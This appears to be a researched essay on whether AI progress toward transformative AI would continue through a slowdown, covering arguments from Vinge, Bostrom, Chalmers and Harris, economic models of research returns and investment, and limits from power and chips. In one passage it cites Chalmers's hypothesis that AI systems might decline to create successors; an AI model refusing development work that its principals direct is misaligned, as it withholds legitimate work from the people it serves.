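# Could AI progress slow before transformative AI, and would economic pressure carry it on until a fundamental barrier?

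## The argument and its premises

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that changes the economy and society about as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. Many forecasters accept that progress towards it may slow but still expect it to arrive. Their reasoning, here called the continued-effort argument, is that a slowdown will not prevent transformative AI because machines able to do most human work would be so valuable that companies and governments will keep funding research until they succeed or reach a fundamental barrier. A fundamental barrier is a limit that no amount of money or effort can overcome.

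The argument is decades older than today's AI systems. It is ambiguous about timing, which matters to anyone making plans, because transformative AI could be certain to arrive eventually and still be unlikely to arrive within twenty years.

### Terms

In *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Karnofsky (2016) defined transformative AI for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation now named Coefficient Giving, as AI that brings about a transition comparable to past revolutions. Because that comparison leaves a lot to judgement, he added a more detailed test. A system passes if it could do, without human help, all the work of scientists developing a technology that brings about such a transition. It also passes if, at roughly the cost of human workers, it could do the tasks that accounted for most full-time jobs or more than half of total wages worldwide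 in 2016. AI-centred technology such as surveillance or autonomous weapons passes too, if it becomes the main driver of such a transition. The test does not require consciousness or skill at everything people can do.

The word is also used more loosely, as when consultants talk of AI transforming business. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) places effects of that size far below the level Karnofsky had in mind. In *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"*, Muehlhauser plotted six measures of human power and well-being across recorded history to show how large a change the term requires. The industrial revolution changed these measures far more than the Black Death, the Scientific Revolution or the two world wars did.

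Progress in AI depends on compute, algorithms, data, researchers and money. Compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) that developers use to train, test or run their systems. Algorithms are the methods by which a system learns and works, and data is what it learns from. Researchers improve the algorithms, and money pays for the chips, the data and the researchers. Effective compute is compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency, which is how much capability a developer gets from a given amount of compute. If a developer uses ten times as much compute, and its researchers find methods that need only a third as much for the same result, effective compute rises thirtyfold. Effective compute does not include data, but a shortage of data can limit the gains from increasing it.

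A slowdown is a fall in the rate of progress that leaves further progress possible. If each year's best model gains five points on a test where its predecessors gained ten, progress has slowed. A bottleneck is a scarce input that limits progress until someone expands or replaces it. A company with the chips and the money for a new data centre may wait years for a connection to the power grid, then progress faster once it is connected. A fundamental barrier is a limit that no one can remove. Light takes about ten milliseconds to travel 3,000 kilometres, so two data centres that far apart cannot send each other a signal any faster, whatever their owners spend. Whether any such limit would keep AI from becoming transformative is a separate question.

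A bottleneck and a barrier can both look at first like an ordinary slowdown in the data, so they are easy to confuse. Idle Words' *Superintelligence* (2016), a talk sceptical of predictions of runaway machine intelligence, distinguishes them in the case of Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip. The talk acknowledges that physics would permit decades more of doubling, and treats economic or political limits separately.

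### Vinge and Bostrom

Vernor Vinge, a computer scientist and science-fiction author, predicted in 1983 that machines would surpass human intelligence. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) added that progress would continue even if every government understood the threat and feared it. He argued that every advance in automation brings an economic, military or even artistic advantage so compelling that a ban merely ensures that someone else gets it first. Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, single out this claim about society as new in their history of such predictions. "If the technological Singularity can happen, it will," Vinge wrote, using "Singularity" to mean the point at which greater-than-human intelligence begins to drive progress.

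The argument depends on the word "can", because competition ensures that people will keep trying but doesn't guarantee that they will succeed. Vinge took seriously a minority conjecture that single neurons compute far more than most researchers believed, which would have made the computers of 1992 as much as ten billion times less powerful than the brain. In that case, he expected hardware to level off in the early 2000s because engineers would be unable to automate the increasingly complex work of designing it. There would be some very powerful machines and a golden age of sorts, but progress would end.

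In *The Future of Humanity*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2009) made the point more generally with his "Technological Completion Conjecture": if scientific and technological development efforts "do not effectively cease", people will obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide. This doesn't require anyone to be racing. If funders neglect a technology, researchers may reach the same capability by an indirect route, or general advances in instruments and understanding may make the neglected route easy enough to need very little effort.

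Bostrom named two ways the conjecture could be false. A technology might be physically possible but so difficult that even an indefinitely long effort would not produce it. Or people might be able to develop it but never do so, even though research in general continued. One could also accept the conjecture but argue that its condition will not hold, because research will at some point effectively cease. Bostrom added that obtaining a capability does not mean anyone will use it. This matters for transformative AI because Karnofsky's detailed test mostly concerns what systems could do, while a transition on the scale of the industrial revolution also requires people to use them.

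### Chalmers's defeaters

Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, set out the argument in steps, so that an opponent has to say which one fails. The steps are that there will be human-level AI, that soon afterwards there will be AI more intelligent than any person, and that soon after that there will be AI as far beyond the most intelligent person as that person is beyond a mouse. Each step is qualified by "absent defeaters", where a defeater is anything that prevents intelligent systems, human or artificial, from exercising a capacity to create intelligent systems. The definition is deliberately narrow, because the conclusion would be close to trivial if anything that stopped the outcome counted as a defeater.

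The argument rests on the principle that people who have a capacity will use it, given enough motivation and reasonably favourable circumstances. Defeaters therefore concern either circumstances or motivation. Chalmers listed disasters and resource shortages under circumstances. He could not rule out a global war that ended all technological progress, but he was less worried about shortages. He noted that most feedback loops in nature run out of energy or some other resource, but he thought foreseeable energy supplies would probably last through many generations of greater-than-human AI. He thought much the same of financial resources.

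Motivation fails if people lose the desire to build such systems as the event draws nearer, or if someone actively prevents them by legal, financial or military means. The AI systems might also decline to create successors. Chalmers considered defeaters of this sort the most likely, whereas proponents of the continued-effort argument tend to treat the will to continue as its safest part. He doubted, though, that active prevention could succeed indefinitely. When he discussed this with cadets and staff at the US military academy at West Point, they agreed that the government would not try to stop the research, since stopping it would only make it more likely that a foreign power got there first, which is the mechanism Vinge described.

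Chalmers distinguished defeaters from structural obstacles, which would mean that the capacity was missing or did not matter. Intelligence might have an upper limit near the human level. He found this implausible because it would be surprising if evolution had just reached the ceiling. People might also be unable to build anything more intelligent than themselves. Or returns might diminish, with a 10% increase in intelligence leading to a 5% increase in the next generation, then 2.5%, and so on. He called this perhaps the most serious structural obstacle. Finally, improving some abilities might not improve the ones people care about, so machines might become ever better at programming without becoming much better at solving scientific or social problems. Chalmers left open how strong that link is, but expected enough of a connection for the result to be interesting.

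### Harris and the indifference to speed

The version of the argument that fits a slowdown most directly comes from the neuroscientist and writer Sam Harris. In his 2016 TED talk, *Can we build AI without losing control over it?*, he asked the audience to picture two doors. Behind the first, people stop improving intelligent machines. Harris could imagine them stopping permanently only if something destroyed civilisation as we know it, such as a nuclear war, a pandemic or an asteroid. Behind the second, people keep improving the machines year after year and eventually build ones more intelligent than themselves.

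Harris based this on three assumptions: intelligence is information processing in physical systems, people will keep improving their machines, and humans are not near the peak of possible intelligence. He argued that the rate of progress does not matter, "because any progress is enough to get us into the end zone". Moore's law does not need to hold, he said: "We just need to keep going." He also called it a non sequitur to reply that superintelligence might be 50 or 100 years away. That was reasonable for his purpose, because he was arguing for early work on safety and nobody knew how long such work would take.

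But the two doors leave out other possibilities. Investors can stop funding AI, or governments can ban its development, without civilisation collapsing. Technical progress can also continue but amount to very little. Chalmers had listed most of these possibilities six years earlier.

Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) go further than any of these in *The future of AI is already written*. They argue that physical constraints and economic incentives have largely fixed the course of civilisation in advance, so that bans can delay full automation but not prevent it. As evidence that technologies arrive when their prerequisites do, they cite simultaneous inventions such as the aluminium-smelting process that Charles Martin Hall and Paul Héroult discovered independently in 1886. Their company, Mechanize, works on automating jobs, and the essay ends by advertising for software engineers. Two critics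 dispute the conclusion but not the strength of the incentives. Kulveit, in *Jan Kulveit's Shortform*, objects that the essay leaves out the possibility that humanity will become better coordinated and so able to choose among technologies. Drago (2025), in *Technocalvinism*, rejects total determinism and argues that societies can develop some technologies ahead of others.

### The premises, with and without a date

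Stripped of their differences, these versions share a common core:

1. Companies, governments and researchers will keep up their effort as long as they expect large gains from it.
2. Continued effort will go on yielding progress.
3. No fundamental barrier lies below the level of transformative AI.
4. Therefore transformative AI will arrive eventually.

The first premise is conditional, so the argument also needs a premise that proponents often leave unstated, that people will keep expecting large gains throughout a slowdown. The barrier premise is weaker than the one Vinge, Chalmers or Harris needed, because they predicted machines far more intelligent than people. A ceiling somewhat above the human level would make that prediction false but would still allow transformative AI by Karnofsky's test.

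The second premise leaves the most unstated. Suppose AI is 100 points short of transformative on some scale and gains 10 points in the first year. If it gains 10 points every year, it becomes transformative in ten years. If each year's gain is 10 divided by the number of the year (10, then 5, then 3.3, then 2.5), the total still passes 100, but only after more than 12,000 years. If the gain halves each year, the total never goes above 20. AI progresses every year in all three cases but never becomes transformative in the third, so Harris's claim that any progress is enough is false as stated. Drew McDermott, an AI researcher, made the same mathematical objection to Chalmers's argument. In his response to 26 commentaries on his article, Chalmers replied that he had stipulated a minimum size for each step. This fixes the logic, but whether real improvements have a minimum size is an empirical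 question. Even the "eventually" in the conclusion requires either such a minimum or gains that shrink slowly enough to add up to the full distance.

The case that takes 12,000 years satisfies every premise but would be useless to a forecaster, so a conclusion without a date can be nearly empty. The economist Robin Hanson objected that Chalmers's conclusion was too weak to be significant, since rising IQ scores and cultural development would eventually produce arbitrarily high intelligence anyway. Chalmers answered that Hanson had ignored "the crucial temporal element", because IQ scores that rise three points a decade would add only 90 points in 300 years. But Chalmers's own "before long" meant within centuries, and he said he had relied on that time frame to make the premises more plausible.

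Forecasting needs a stronger version of the argument, with a specific year. Transformative AI will arrive by that year if effort stays high enough until then, if the resulting progress covers the remaining distance in the time available, and if no barrier stands in the way and no bottleneck takes too long to clear. Unlike the undated version, this one requires estimates of the distance left, the rate of progress after the slowdown and the length of the slowdown.

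Practical decisions usually depend on when transformative AI will arrive. In 2016, Karnofsky estimated at least a 10% chance that it would arrive within 20 years, and wrote that this belief was an important reason for giving AI such high priority among causes. Predictions of the date have also held up less well than the general claim. I. J. Good, the statistician who first described an "intelligence explosion", expected an ultraintelligent machine before the end of the twentieth century. Vinge said he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence came before 2005 or after 2030.

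People who agree that full automation will eventually happen can disagree by decades about when. Barnett and Erdil, two of the three writers who call it inevitable, compared their timelines for key milestones in Epoch AI's *Disagreements on AGI timelines* and found that they differed by factors of two or three. According to the *Summary of Epoch's AI timelines podcast*, Barnett's median date for US economic growth to exceed 5% a year fell between 2035 and 2040, and Erdil's between 2055 and 2060. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2025) wrote that he was "moderately bearish in the short term, and explosively bullish in the long term".

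### How the argument could fail

Efforts to advance AI could stop if investors lost patience, lenders called in their loans, governments prohibited the work, or a war destroyed the means of doing it. Funding for AI has collapsed before, at a much smaller scale. Economic theory can help assess whether it pays to continue as returns fall, companies' revenue and debt can help show how long they can afford to, and the record of deliberate restraint can help show whether anyone could make them stop. Fisher and Severini observe that believing advanced AI is inevitable creates pressure to be first, so if it does become inevitable, it will be largely because enough powerful competitors believed it was.

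Effort could also continue but produce too little progress. Fisher and Severini describe a world of stagnation, in which bottlenecks become more numerous and harder to remove faster than innovations can remove them. They contrast this with the inventor Ray Kurzweil's theory that each technology levels off in an S-shaped curve while its successor starts a steeper one, so that overall progress never flattens. His critic Theodore Modis thinks the whole sequence may be the middle of one larger S-curve. Experiments and measurements of AI capability can show how much progress an extra unit of effort produces now, and the history of other technologies shows how often a successor arrived in time.

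Developers could instead meet a fundamental barrier. Engineers can calculate how far physics allows chips, power supplies and data centres to grow. Arguments from mathematics and the nature of intelligence address whether there is a lower limit. The human brain proves that matter can support general intelligence.

These failures overlap. Chalmers conceded that there is no sharp line between circumstances that stop people from using a capacity and circumstances that mean they never had it, and gave resource limits as his example. Poor returns can also end the effort, because investors who see little progress may stop expecting the large gains on which the opening premise depends. Work would then halt without having reached a fundamental barrier. The undated argument can still hold if someone later resumes the work, but a forecast for a particular year may fail, so estimates of how long a slowdown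 would last matter far more to the dated version.

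## Economic theory of effort under diminishing returns

Harris's claim that any progress is enough fails if gains shrink too quickly, so the continued-effort argument needs an account of how quickly they shrink. Economists who study innovation use an equation called a research production function, which gives the rate of technical progress from research effort and the level of technology already reached. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, apply to AI a version that the economist Charles Jones introduced in 1995 to describe growth in whole economies:

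dA/dt = k A^(1−b) E^l

Here *A* is algorithmic efficiency, *E* is research effort and *k* is a constant that sets the units. The exponent *l* is the return to effort at a given moment. If *l* is 1, twice the effort produces twice the progress. If *l* is 0.5, twice the effort produces only 41% more, because teams working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work. The exponent *b* measures how fast ideas get harder to find. Dividing both sides by *A* shows what it does:

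growth rate of A = k E^l / A^b

Past discoveries don't affect the growth rate if *b* is zero. If *b* is 0.5, a hundredfold gain in efficiency cuts the growth rate to a tenth of what it was, unless effort rises to compensate.

Growth stays steady only if the top and bottom of that fraction grow at the same rate. The top grows at *l* times the growth rate of effort (*E*), and the bottom at *b* times the growth rate of efficiency (*A*), so in the steady state efficiency grows at *l*/*b* times the growth rate of effort. Growth tends to return to this rate. If efficiency grows faster, the bottom of the fraction outgrows the top and its growth slows. If efficiency grows more slowly, its growth speeds up. Whitfill and colleagues put the half-life of this adjustment at a matter of months when research inputs grow as fast as they have recently.

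Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) give a rough value for *l*/*b* in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, a paper on AI systems that help build their successors. By their figures, algorithmic efficiency tripled each year while research staff and computing capacity also roughly tripled, which makes the ratio about 1. At that ratio, if research effort grew by only 20% a year, algorithmic efficiency would soon grow by only about 20% a year too. Developers have made steady progress because they kept increasing their inputs, much as Bloom and colleagues found in industries from agriculture to semiconductors.

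### When effort stops growing

Suppose developers keep every researcher and computer they have but add no more. With effort constant and *A* starting at 1, the equation has a simple solution, in which *g* is the starting growth rate and *t* is time in years:

A^b = 1 + b g t

A thousandfold gain therefore takes (1000^b − 1)/(b g) years. Whitfill and colleagues estimate that algorithmic efficiency has been growing about 3.5-fold a year, which makes *g* equal to ln 3.5, or about 1.25. Starting from that rate, flat effort gives these waiting times:

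| How fast ideas get harder to find (*b*) | Tenfold gain | Hundredfold gain | Thousandfold gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (growth never slows) | 1.8 years | 3.7 years | 5.5 years |
| 0.25 | 2.5 years | 6.9 years | 15 years |
| 0.5 | 3.5 years | 14 years | 49 years |
| 1 | 7.2 years | 79 years | 800 years |

Progress continues in every row, so the continued-effort argument holds as long as it sets no date. Whether it holds for a particular date depends heavily on *b* and on how much more improvement transformative AI requires. If it requires only a tenfold gain, the rows differ by about five years. If it requires a thousandfold gain, a forecaster can infer almost nothing from continued effort about whether transformative AI will arrive this century.

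The evidence on *b* is indirect, because economists can estimate the ratio *l*/*b* more easily than either exponent. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) collects published estimates of the ratio, including 0.83 for computer chess, 1.2 and 1.26 for computer vision, 1.89 for language models, and a range of 1 to 4 from a comparison of several fields. If *l* is 1, these figures put *b* between 0.25 and 1.2, a range as wide as the table's. If researchers duplicate a lot of each other's work, *l* is below 1 and *b* is proportionally lower, so the waits are shorter.

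Flat spending would slow progress much less than flat effort, because chips improve. According to the Google DeepMind report *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), compute per dollar has grown about 1.5-fold a year for six decades. Suppose that research effort consists entirely of computer experiments, that *l* and *b* are both 1, and that a constant budget buys 1.5 times as much compute each year. The thousandfold gain then takes about 14 years instead of 800. If researchers count for half of research effort and their number stays constant, it takes about 25 years. The longest waits in the table therefore require chips to stop improving as well. The table also leaves out the compute that developers use to train their final models. If they can keep buying more of it, effective compute will grow faster than algorithmic efficiency.

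If effort instead falls by a tenth every year, with *b* at 0.5 and *l* at 1, algorithmic efficiency rises every year but never reaches 50 times its starting level, although there is no fundamental barrier. Even the undated argument therefore requires that effort not dwindle away, which depends on the people who fund it.

### When investors keep paying

An investor will put in another dollar if the expected return on that dollar exceeds the cost of capital, which is what the money could earn elsewhere at similar risk. Further spending may therefore not be worthwhile even if earlier spending was hugely profitable, or may be worthwhile even if earlier spending lost money.

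Wachter and Wachter (2026), in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, apply this condition to data centres and chips. In their model, companies add AI capital until its expected marginal product equals the return investors require plus depreciation. They set the required return at 15% a year and depreciation at 25%, since servers last about four years. Companies must therefore expect the last dollar invested to bring in about 40 cents a year.

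The hope of a breakthrough can raise investment. Wachter and Wachter suppose that productivity in the AI sector occasionally jumps by a factor of about 2.7. A 50% chance of a jump in the coming year justifies a capital stock 78% larger than companies would want if they expected none. In the version of their model without construction delays, companies invest about $1.7 trillion in 2028 in the hope of such a jump. If it does not come, investment drops to $741 billion the next year, just enough to replace worn-out equipment. It settles at $441 billion a year once the chance of another jump has fallen to about 4% a year. In this scenario, AI still works as well as before and nothing physical prevents further progress, but investment falls because another breakthrough seems unlikely.

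Delay also weakens the incentive, even if investors remain certain of success. A thousandfold gain takes 15 years with *b* at 0.25 and 49 years with *b* at 0.5. At a required return of 15%, a trillion dollars is worth about $120 billion today if it will arrive in 15 years, but only about $1 billion if it will arrive in 49. A more patient funder who required 5%, the return that Wachter and Wachter assume for the rest of the economy, would value the later payoff at about $92 billion. A large payoff is therefore not enough to establish that private investors will pursue it through a long slowdown, though a government with a longer horizon might.

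A slowdown in research can increase spending. Suppose a capability would be worth $100 billion to a company and is expected to cost $20 billion to develop. If research turns out to be half as productive, the cost doubles to $40 billion, and the company still goes ahead, spending twice as much. If the cost rises to $120 billion, more than the capability is worth, the company stops spending. Spending can thus climb through much of a slowdown and then stop abruptly. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns of such a reversal if investments of hundreds of billions of dollars fail to generate revenue. Companies may then cut investment sharply, and training compute could no longer keep growing fivefold a year. Capability would then depend more on better algorithms.

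*AI worsens climate change, integrated assessment shows* (2026) adds AI to a model of the economy and the climate. When AI only speeds up innovation, the best share of output to invest in AI declines over time because ideas become harder to find. When AI only automates tasks, the best share generally rises because the benefits of automation build up gradually. With both effects, the share falls at first and rises in the long run. Slower research need not end investment if companies can still find more work for the AI they already have.

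Competition can also lead companies to spend more or less than would be best for investors as a group. In a race likely to have a single winner, each company invests as if it might win, so together they spend more than the prize justifies. Wachter and Wachter see signs of this in AI, where the largest companies are building data centres to serve overlapping markets. Such a race can sustain effort for a time after the combined return has become poor, but it also makes losses more likely, and with them the kind of sudden retreat in their model. When rivals can copy a discovery, companies tend to spend too little, because the one that paid for the research receives only part of its value.

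### What the prize would justify

Epoch AI's *GATE* (Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model, 2025) attempts to calculate how much investment the prospect of automation would justify. In the model, investment buys chips, data centres and research, which increase effective compute. More effective compute lets AI do a larger share of the tasks in the economy. This raises output, and some of the extra output goes back into AI. The model includes diminishing returns to research and extra costs for expanding computing capacity too quickly.

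With the model's standard settings, the best amount to invest in AI in 2025 was about $25 trillion, or 24% of world output. Potlogea and Ho (2025), in *AI and explosive growth redux*, attribute this figure to the value of automating all work. Workers worldwide earn about $50 trillion a year, and AI able to do all their work would capture much of that sum. Bringing full automation forward by even a short time can therefore justify enormous spending. By comparison, Stargate, the data-centre project that OpenAI and its partners announced in 2025, was to cost $500 billion.

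Potlogea and Ho tested two explanations for the gap between the model and reality. The first was that AI companies capture only a small part of the value of their research, but allowing for this barely changed the initial investment. The second was that investors don't know how much work AI will ever be able to do. When the model also assumed even odds that AI could automate either all tasks or at most 30% of them, the best level of investment fell from 24% of world output to about 15%, which is still far more than anyone spends. They suggest other reasons, such as fear of regulation or punitive taxes and the unknown cost of automating physical work, but could not identify the main one. They also concede that investors may see that the model is wrong in some important way.

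There are good reasons to doubt the exact figure. In the GATE model, a single benevolent planner makes the decisions to maximise a typical household's long-run consumption (*GATE*, 2025). Unlike a company, this planner cannot go bankrupt, lose customers to a rival or be replaced by impatient shareholders. The model also leaves out the supply of data and treats software as a perfect substitute for human labour, even in jobs that would need a robot. Epoch AI recommends reading the results as a qualitative description.

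GATE's most important assumption for the continued-effort argument is that any task can be automated once enough compute and innovation accumulate, which rules out a fundamental barrier from the start. GATE is good evidence that the incentive would be very large if the technology could work, but it cannot show that the technology will work.

### Investment in steps

Later in 2025, Epoch AI published a different account of investors' behaviour, which describes GATE's $25 trillion figure as dubious. The second phase of xAI's Colossus data centre required nearly $10 billion of hardware. Building a thousand times as much would cost at least $10 trillion, and nobody knows what it would earn. In this account, an investor can instead pay for a tenfold expansion, sell the resulting AI and use the revenue to decide whether to pay for the next expansion. If revenue from the first expansion is disappointing,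 the investor has lost about $100 billion rather than $10 trillion.

Caution of this kind slows growth because each step takes longer than the last. The lead time, between deciding to build computing capacity and having it in use, depends on what stands in the way, and larger projects run into slower constraints:

| Main constraint | Company's investment in compute | Estimated lead time |
|---|---|---|
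| Renting AI chips | Under $30 million | About 0 years |
| Buying AI chips | $30 million to $1 billion | About 0.5 years |
| Building a data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| Building a very large data centre or power plant | $10 billion to $30 billion | 2–3 years |
| Substantially upgrading a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| Building a new cutting-edge chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

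Epoch AI's best guess is that every tenfold increase in scale adds about a year to lead times. It estimated that OpenAI had more than $15 billion worth of compute in 2025 and that this stock was growing about 2.2-fold a year. At that pace, the company would have a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030. The longer lead times would delay this to about 2035.

All these constraints delay the trillion-dollar cluster by about five years but don't prevent it. Longer lead times also mean investors learn more slowly. If each step takes four or five years, they get only about two chances a decade to see results and decide whether to continue, and a single disappointing result could hold back spending for years.

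Epoch AI's caveats mostly concern how far companies could shorten the wait. xAI built the first phase of Colossus in 122 days, when one to two years is more typical, and companies can apply for permits before they have funding. A government crash programme might build faster still, and AI and robots might also speed up construction. If investors could better predict an AI system's economic value, they could commit to the next step before the last one had paid off. Epoch AI said each tenfold increase might add as little as four months to the wait. It also noted that the argument applies to a company's whole stock of compute, so a company could keep increasing its training compute fivefold a year for another year or two by giving training a larger share of that stock. The wait could also be longer than Epoch AI estimated, because it may have overlooked some bottlenecks, such as a shortage of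 skilled workers.

Investors have shown no clear sign of losing confidence since then. In June 2026, Wachter and Wachter reported forecasts that the five largest builders of AI data centres would roughly double their capital expenditure that year. These forecasts are weak evidence about lead times, though, because they measure spending rather than capacity in use.

### When AI does the research

So far, people have supplied the research effort. If AI can do research, progress also adds to that effort. Suppose AI does all the research, running on a fixed stock of chips. When algorithmic efficiency doubles, the same chips can do twice as much research, so *E* rises in proportion to *A*. Substituting this into the research production function makes the growth rate of *A* proportional to A^(l−b).

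If *l* exceeds *b*, each gain in efficiency raises research effort more than it raises the difficulty of the next gain, and growth accelerates. If the two are equal, growth continues at a constant rate. If *l* is smaller than *b*, growth slows, but more gently than with flat effort, and the flat-effort formula applies with *b* − *l* in place of *b*. For example, with *b* at 1 and *l* at 0.5, a thousandfold gain takes 49 years instead of 800. Automated research can therefore shorten a forecast greatly even when it is too weak to make growth accelerate.

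With *l* at 1 and *b* at 0.5, efficiency would rise a thousandfold in about a year and a half and become infinite soon afterwards, which no physical system does. Genewein and colleagues note that frictions in finite systems usually slow such growth long before that point, producing an S-shaped curve, but that nobody knows when these frictions would begin to matter for AI research.

The condition for acceleration is that *l*/*b*, the ratio that also governs the steady state, is above 1. Most of the central estimates that Tadepalli collects are slightly above 1. His own model separates capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do, from efficiency, the amount of research a unit of compute supplies on those tasks. Acceleration requires both to improve fast enough. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need people hold back the rest, and if only capability improves, a fixed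 supply of AI labour has to cover more tasks.

Each kind of improvement has its own return, which must exceed 1. Tadepalli estimates the return on capability at 3.45, with a 95% interval from 0.60 to 8.22, and the return on efficiency at 1.07, with an interval from 0.45 to 2.52. When he drew the inputs at random from the range of published evidence, both returns exceeded 1 in 49% of draws. He cautions that this is not the probability of an intelligence explosion, because the data are noisy and come from past AI development. The more robust result is that the return on efficiency was lower than the return on capability in 80% of draws.

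Cunningham and colleagues reached a slightly more negative conclusion using a different method. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests. Tripling algorithmic efficiency raises a model's score by about seven points. For the process to sustain itself, those seven points must in turn roughly triple research effort, which requires a gain of about 15% per point. Between February 2025 and mid-2026, Anthropic's publicly available models gained 16 points, and some of its engineers reported that AI had made them four times as productive. Even a fourfold gain would be only about 9% per point. Cunningham and colleagues think the reported gain is very likely overstated. A twofold gain would be about 4% per point. They also think that the gain per point is rising, so acceleration may begin later.

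This comparison is sensitive to its inputs. Cunningham and colleagues assumed that algorithmic efficiency triples each year, but they also list an estimate of tenfold. With that figure and the same growth in research effort, the threshold would be about 7% per point, and a 9% gain would exceed it. But companies have recently begun using far more compute to run AI systems that write research code. If total research effort is growing faster than the calculation assumes, each unit of effort is achieving less, and the threshold is higher. It remains unclear whether AI research can now sustain its own acceleration.

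### Experiments as a bottleneck

AI researchers also need compute to test their ideas. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that only about 10% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to final training runs, and the rest to experiments and other development work. If a company had ten times as many AI researchers but no more chips for experiments, the researchers could propose ten times as many ideas but could not test ten times as many. They might choose their experiments better, but each additional researcher would add less.

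Whitfill and colleagues go further and treat experimental compute as the only input to algorithmic progress. Under this assumption, better AI does not raise *E*, so software alone cannot produce runaway growth. If the supply of chips stops growing, the waiting times for flat effort apply again, however many AI researchers a company can run. Whitfill and colleagues call the assumption contestable and adopt it partly because it simplifies the mathematics. Tadepalli's model, by contrast, leaves out limits on experimental compute, so his 49% does not account for them.

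How much experiments limit AI progress depends on how easily thinking can replace them. Cunningham and colleagues report that an attempt to measure this from the relative prices of labour and compute was inconclusive. They suggest that laboratories could give teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and compute and compare the results or, more cheaply, ask research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the staff or twice the compute. It is also unclear whether experiments must grow along with the models. If small experiments are a reliable guide to large models, better algorithms will reduce the compute needed for testing, and experiments will limit progress less as AI improves.

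Some evidence suggests that better algorithms can't be fully relied on to sustain progress if compute stops growing. Cunningham and colleagues cite work by Gundlach and colleagues, who found that algorithms for the main stage of training improved about 2.5-fold a year at the largest scales but only 1.5-fold at small ones. In the extreme case, a better algorithm brings no benefit until a developer has enough training compute to use it, so capability stalls when compute stops growing. But researchers may have found methods that work best at large scale because they expected compute to keep growing. With a fixed supply of chips, they might have looked for different methods.

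Acceleration could also stop because AI can speed up only part of the work. Suppose training a model involves two processes that each use half of the compute, and AI can improve only one. Even if AI reduces the compute for that process to zero, overall efficiency only doubles. Cunningham and colleagues call this a growth spurt, in which progress speeds up, then slows again unless AI also learns to improve the other process. They expect AI to help most where results are easy to check, such as making a model run faster, and less in designing new kinds of model.

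Over a longer period, the supply of chips can grow, because more capable AI can earn money that pays for more compute. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) add this economic feedback to the technological one. In a simple simulation based on recent trends, full automation of software research and 5% automation of research in other fields led to infinite growth within six years. They found that this result holds despite bottlenecks if automation spreads through the remaining tasks fast enough. In a review of growth theory, the economists Trammell and Korinek conclude that machines able to make more machines would raise growth dramatically by themselves, while automated research would speed up the transformation but might not produce it alone.

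Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive growth from AI automation*, give a condition for this wider process. They assume that AI can replace workers throughout the economy, so that investment can increase the supply of labour as well as machines. Growth then accelerates if the return to research (*l*/*b* for technology as a whole) and the return to scale in production add up to more than 1. If doubling all the machines and AI workers doubles output, the return to scale is already 1, and any positive return to research is enough. This condition is much easier to meet than the one for software alone, but it assumes the broad automation whose arrival is in question. The wider process is also slower, because companies must earn the money and build the factories before the extra compute exists.

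## Engineering calculations of physical limits

More compute requires electricity, chips, memory and cables, and any of these can run short even when investors are willing to pay. Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030* (2024) estimated how large a training run each of them would allow by the end of the decade. For scale, GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP to train. Leaving aside the supply of training data, the estimates were:

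| Input | What one developer might have by 2030 | Largest training run (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Power at a single site | 1–5 gigawatts (GW) | 10^28 to 3 × 10^29 |
| Power across many US sites | 2–45 GW | 2 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^30 |
| AI chips | 20–400 million H100 equivalents | 10^29 to 5 × 10^30 |
| Links between data centres | 4–20 million gigabits a second | 3 × 10^29 to 2 × 10^31 |
| Delay within the run | Similar to 2024 chips and networks | 3 × 10^30 to 10^32 |

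A gigawatt is roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. The H100 is a 2022 Nvidia chip that analysts use as a unit of computing capacity. Epoch AI concluded that a training run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP, ten thousand times the size of GPT-4's, would probably be feasible by 2030. It expected power to be the tightest limit, followed by chips. By 2026, industry analysts ranked chips as the tightest limit, followed by power.

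### Electric power

Epoch AI estimated that a training run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP would need about 6 GW of power. It started from Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, whose training cluster needed 27 MW. The larger run would use 5,000 times as much compute, but Epoch AI expected chips to become four times as efficient, simpler arithmetic to double efficiency again and training to last three times as long, which together reduce the power needed by a factor of 24. Later estimates are similar. In a white paper with EPRI, an electricity research institute, Epoch AI forecast that the largest training runs of 2030 would draw 4 to 16 GW. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI supercomputers* extrapolated to 9 GW for the largest system.

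The record for power capacity at a single AI data centre has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. Amazon's site at New Carlisle, Indiana, had about 1.1 GW when Epoch AI listed it as the largest known. If that trend continued, a single site would pass 6 GW in 2028 and 16 GW in 2029. But growth is unlikely to be that smooth. In June 2026, Epoch AI expected no site to have meaningfully more computing capacity than xAI's Colossus 2 until the second half of 2027.

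The grid is the slowest part of the power supply to expand. Transmission lines in the United States typically take about ten years to build, and new power plants have recently waited an average of five years for a connection. Companies avoid both delays by generating power on site. Dylan Patel, who runs the chip-research firm SemiAnalysis, said in March 2026 that his firm was tracking 16 manufacturers of gas-fired generating equipment with hundreds of gigawatts of orders from data centres. The equipment includes ship engines, converted aircraft engines and fuel cells. He expected about half of the data-centre capacity that companies add towards the end of the decade to have its own power supply.

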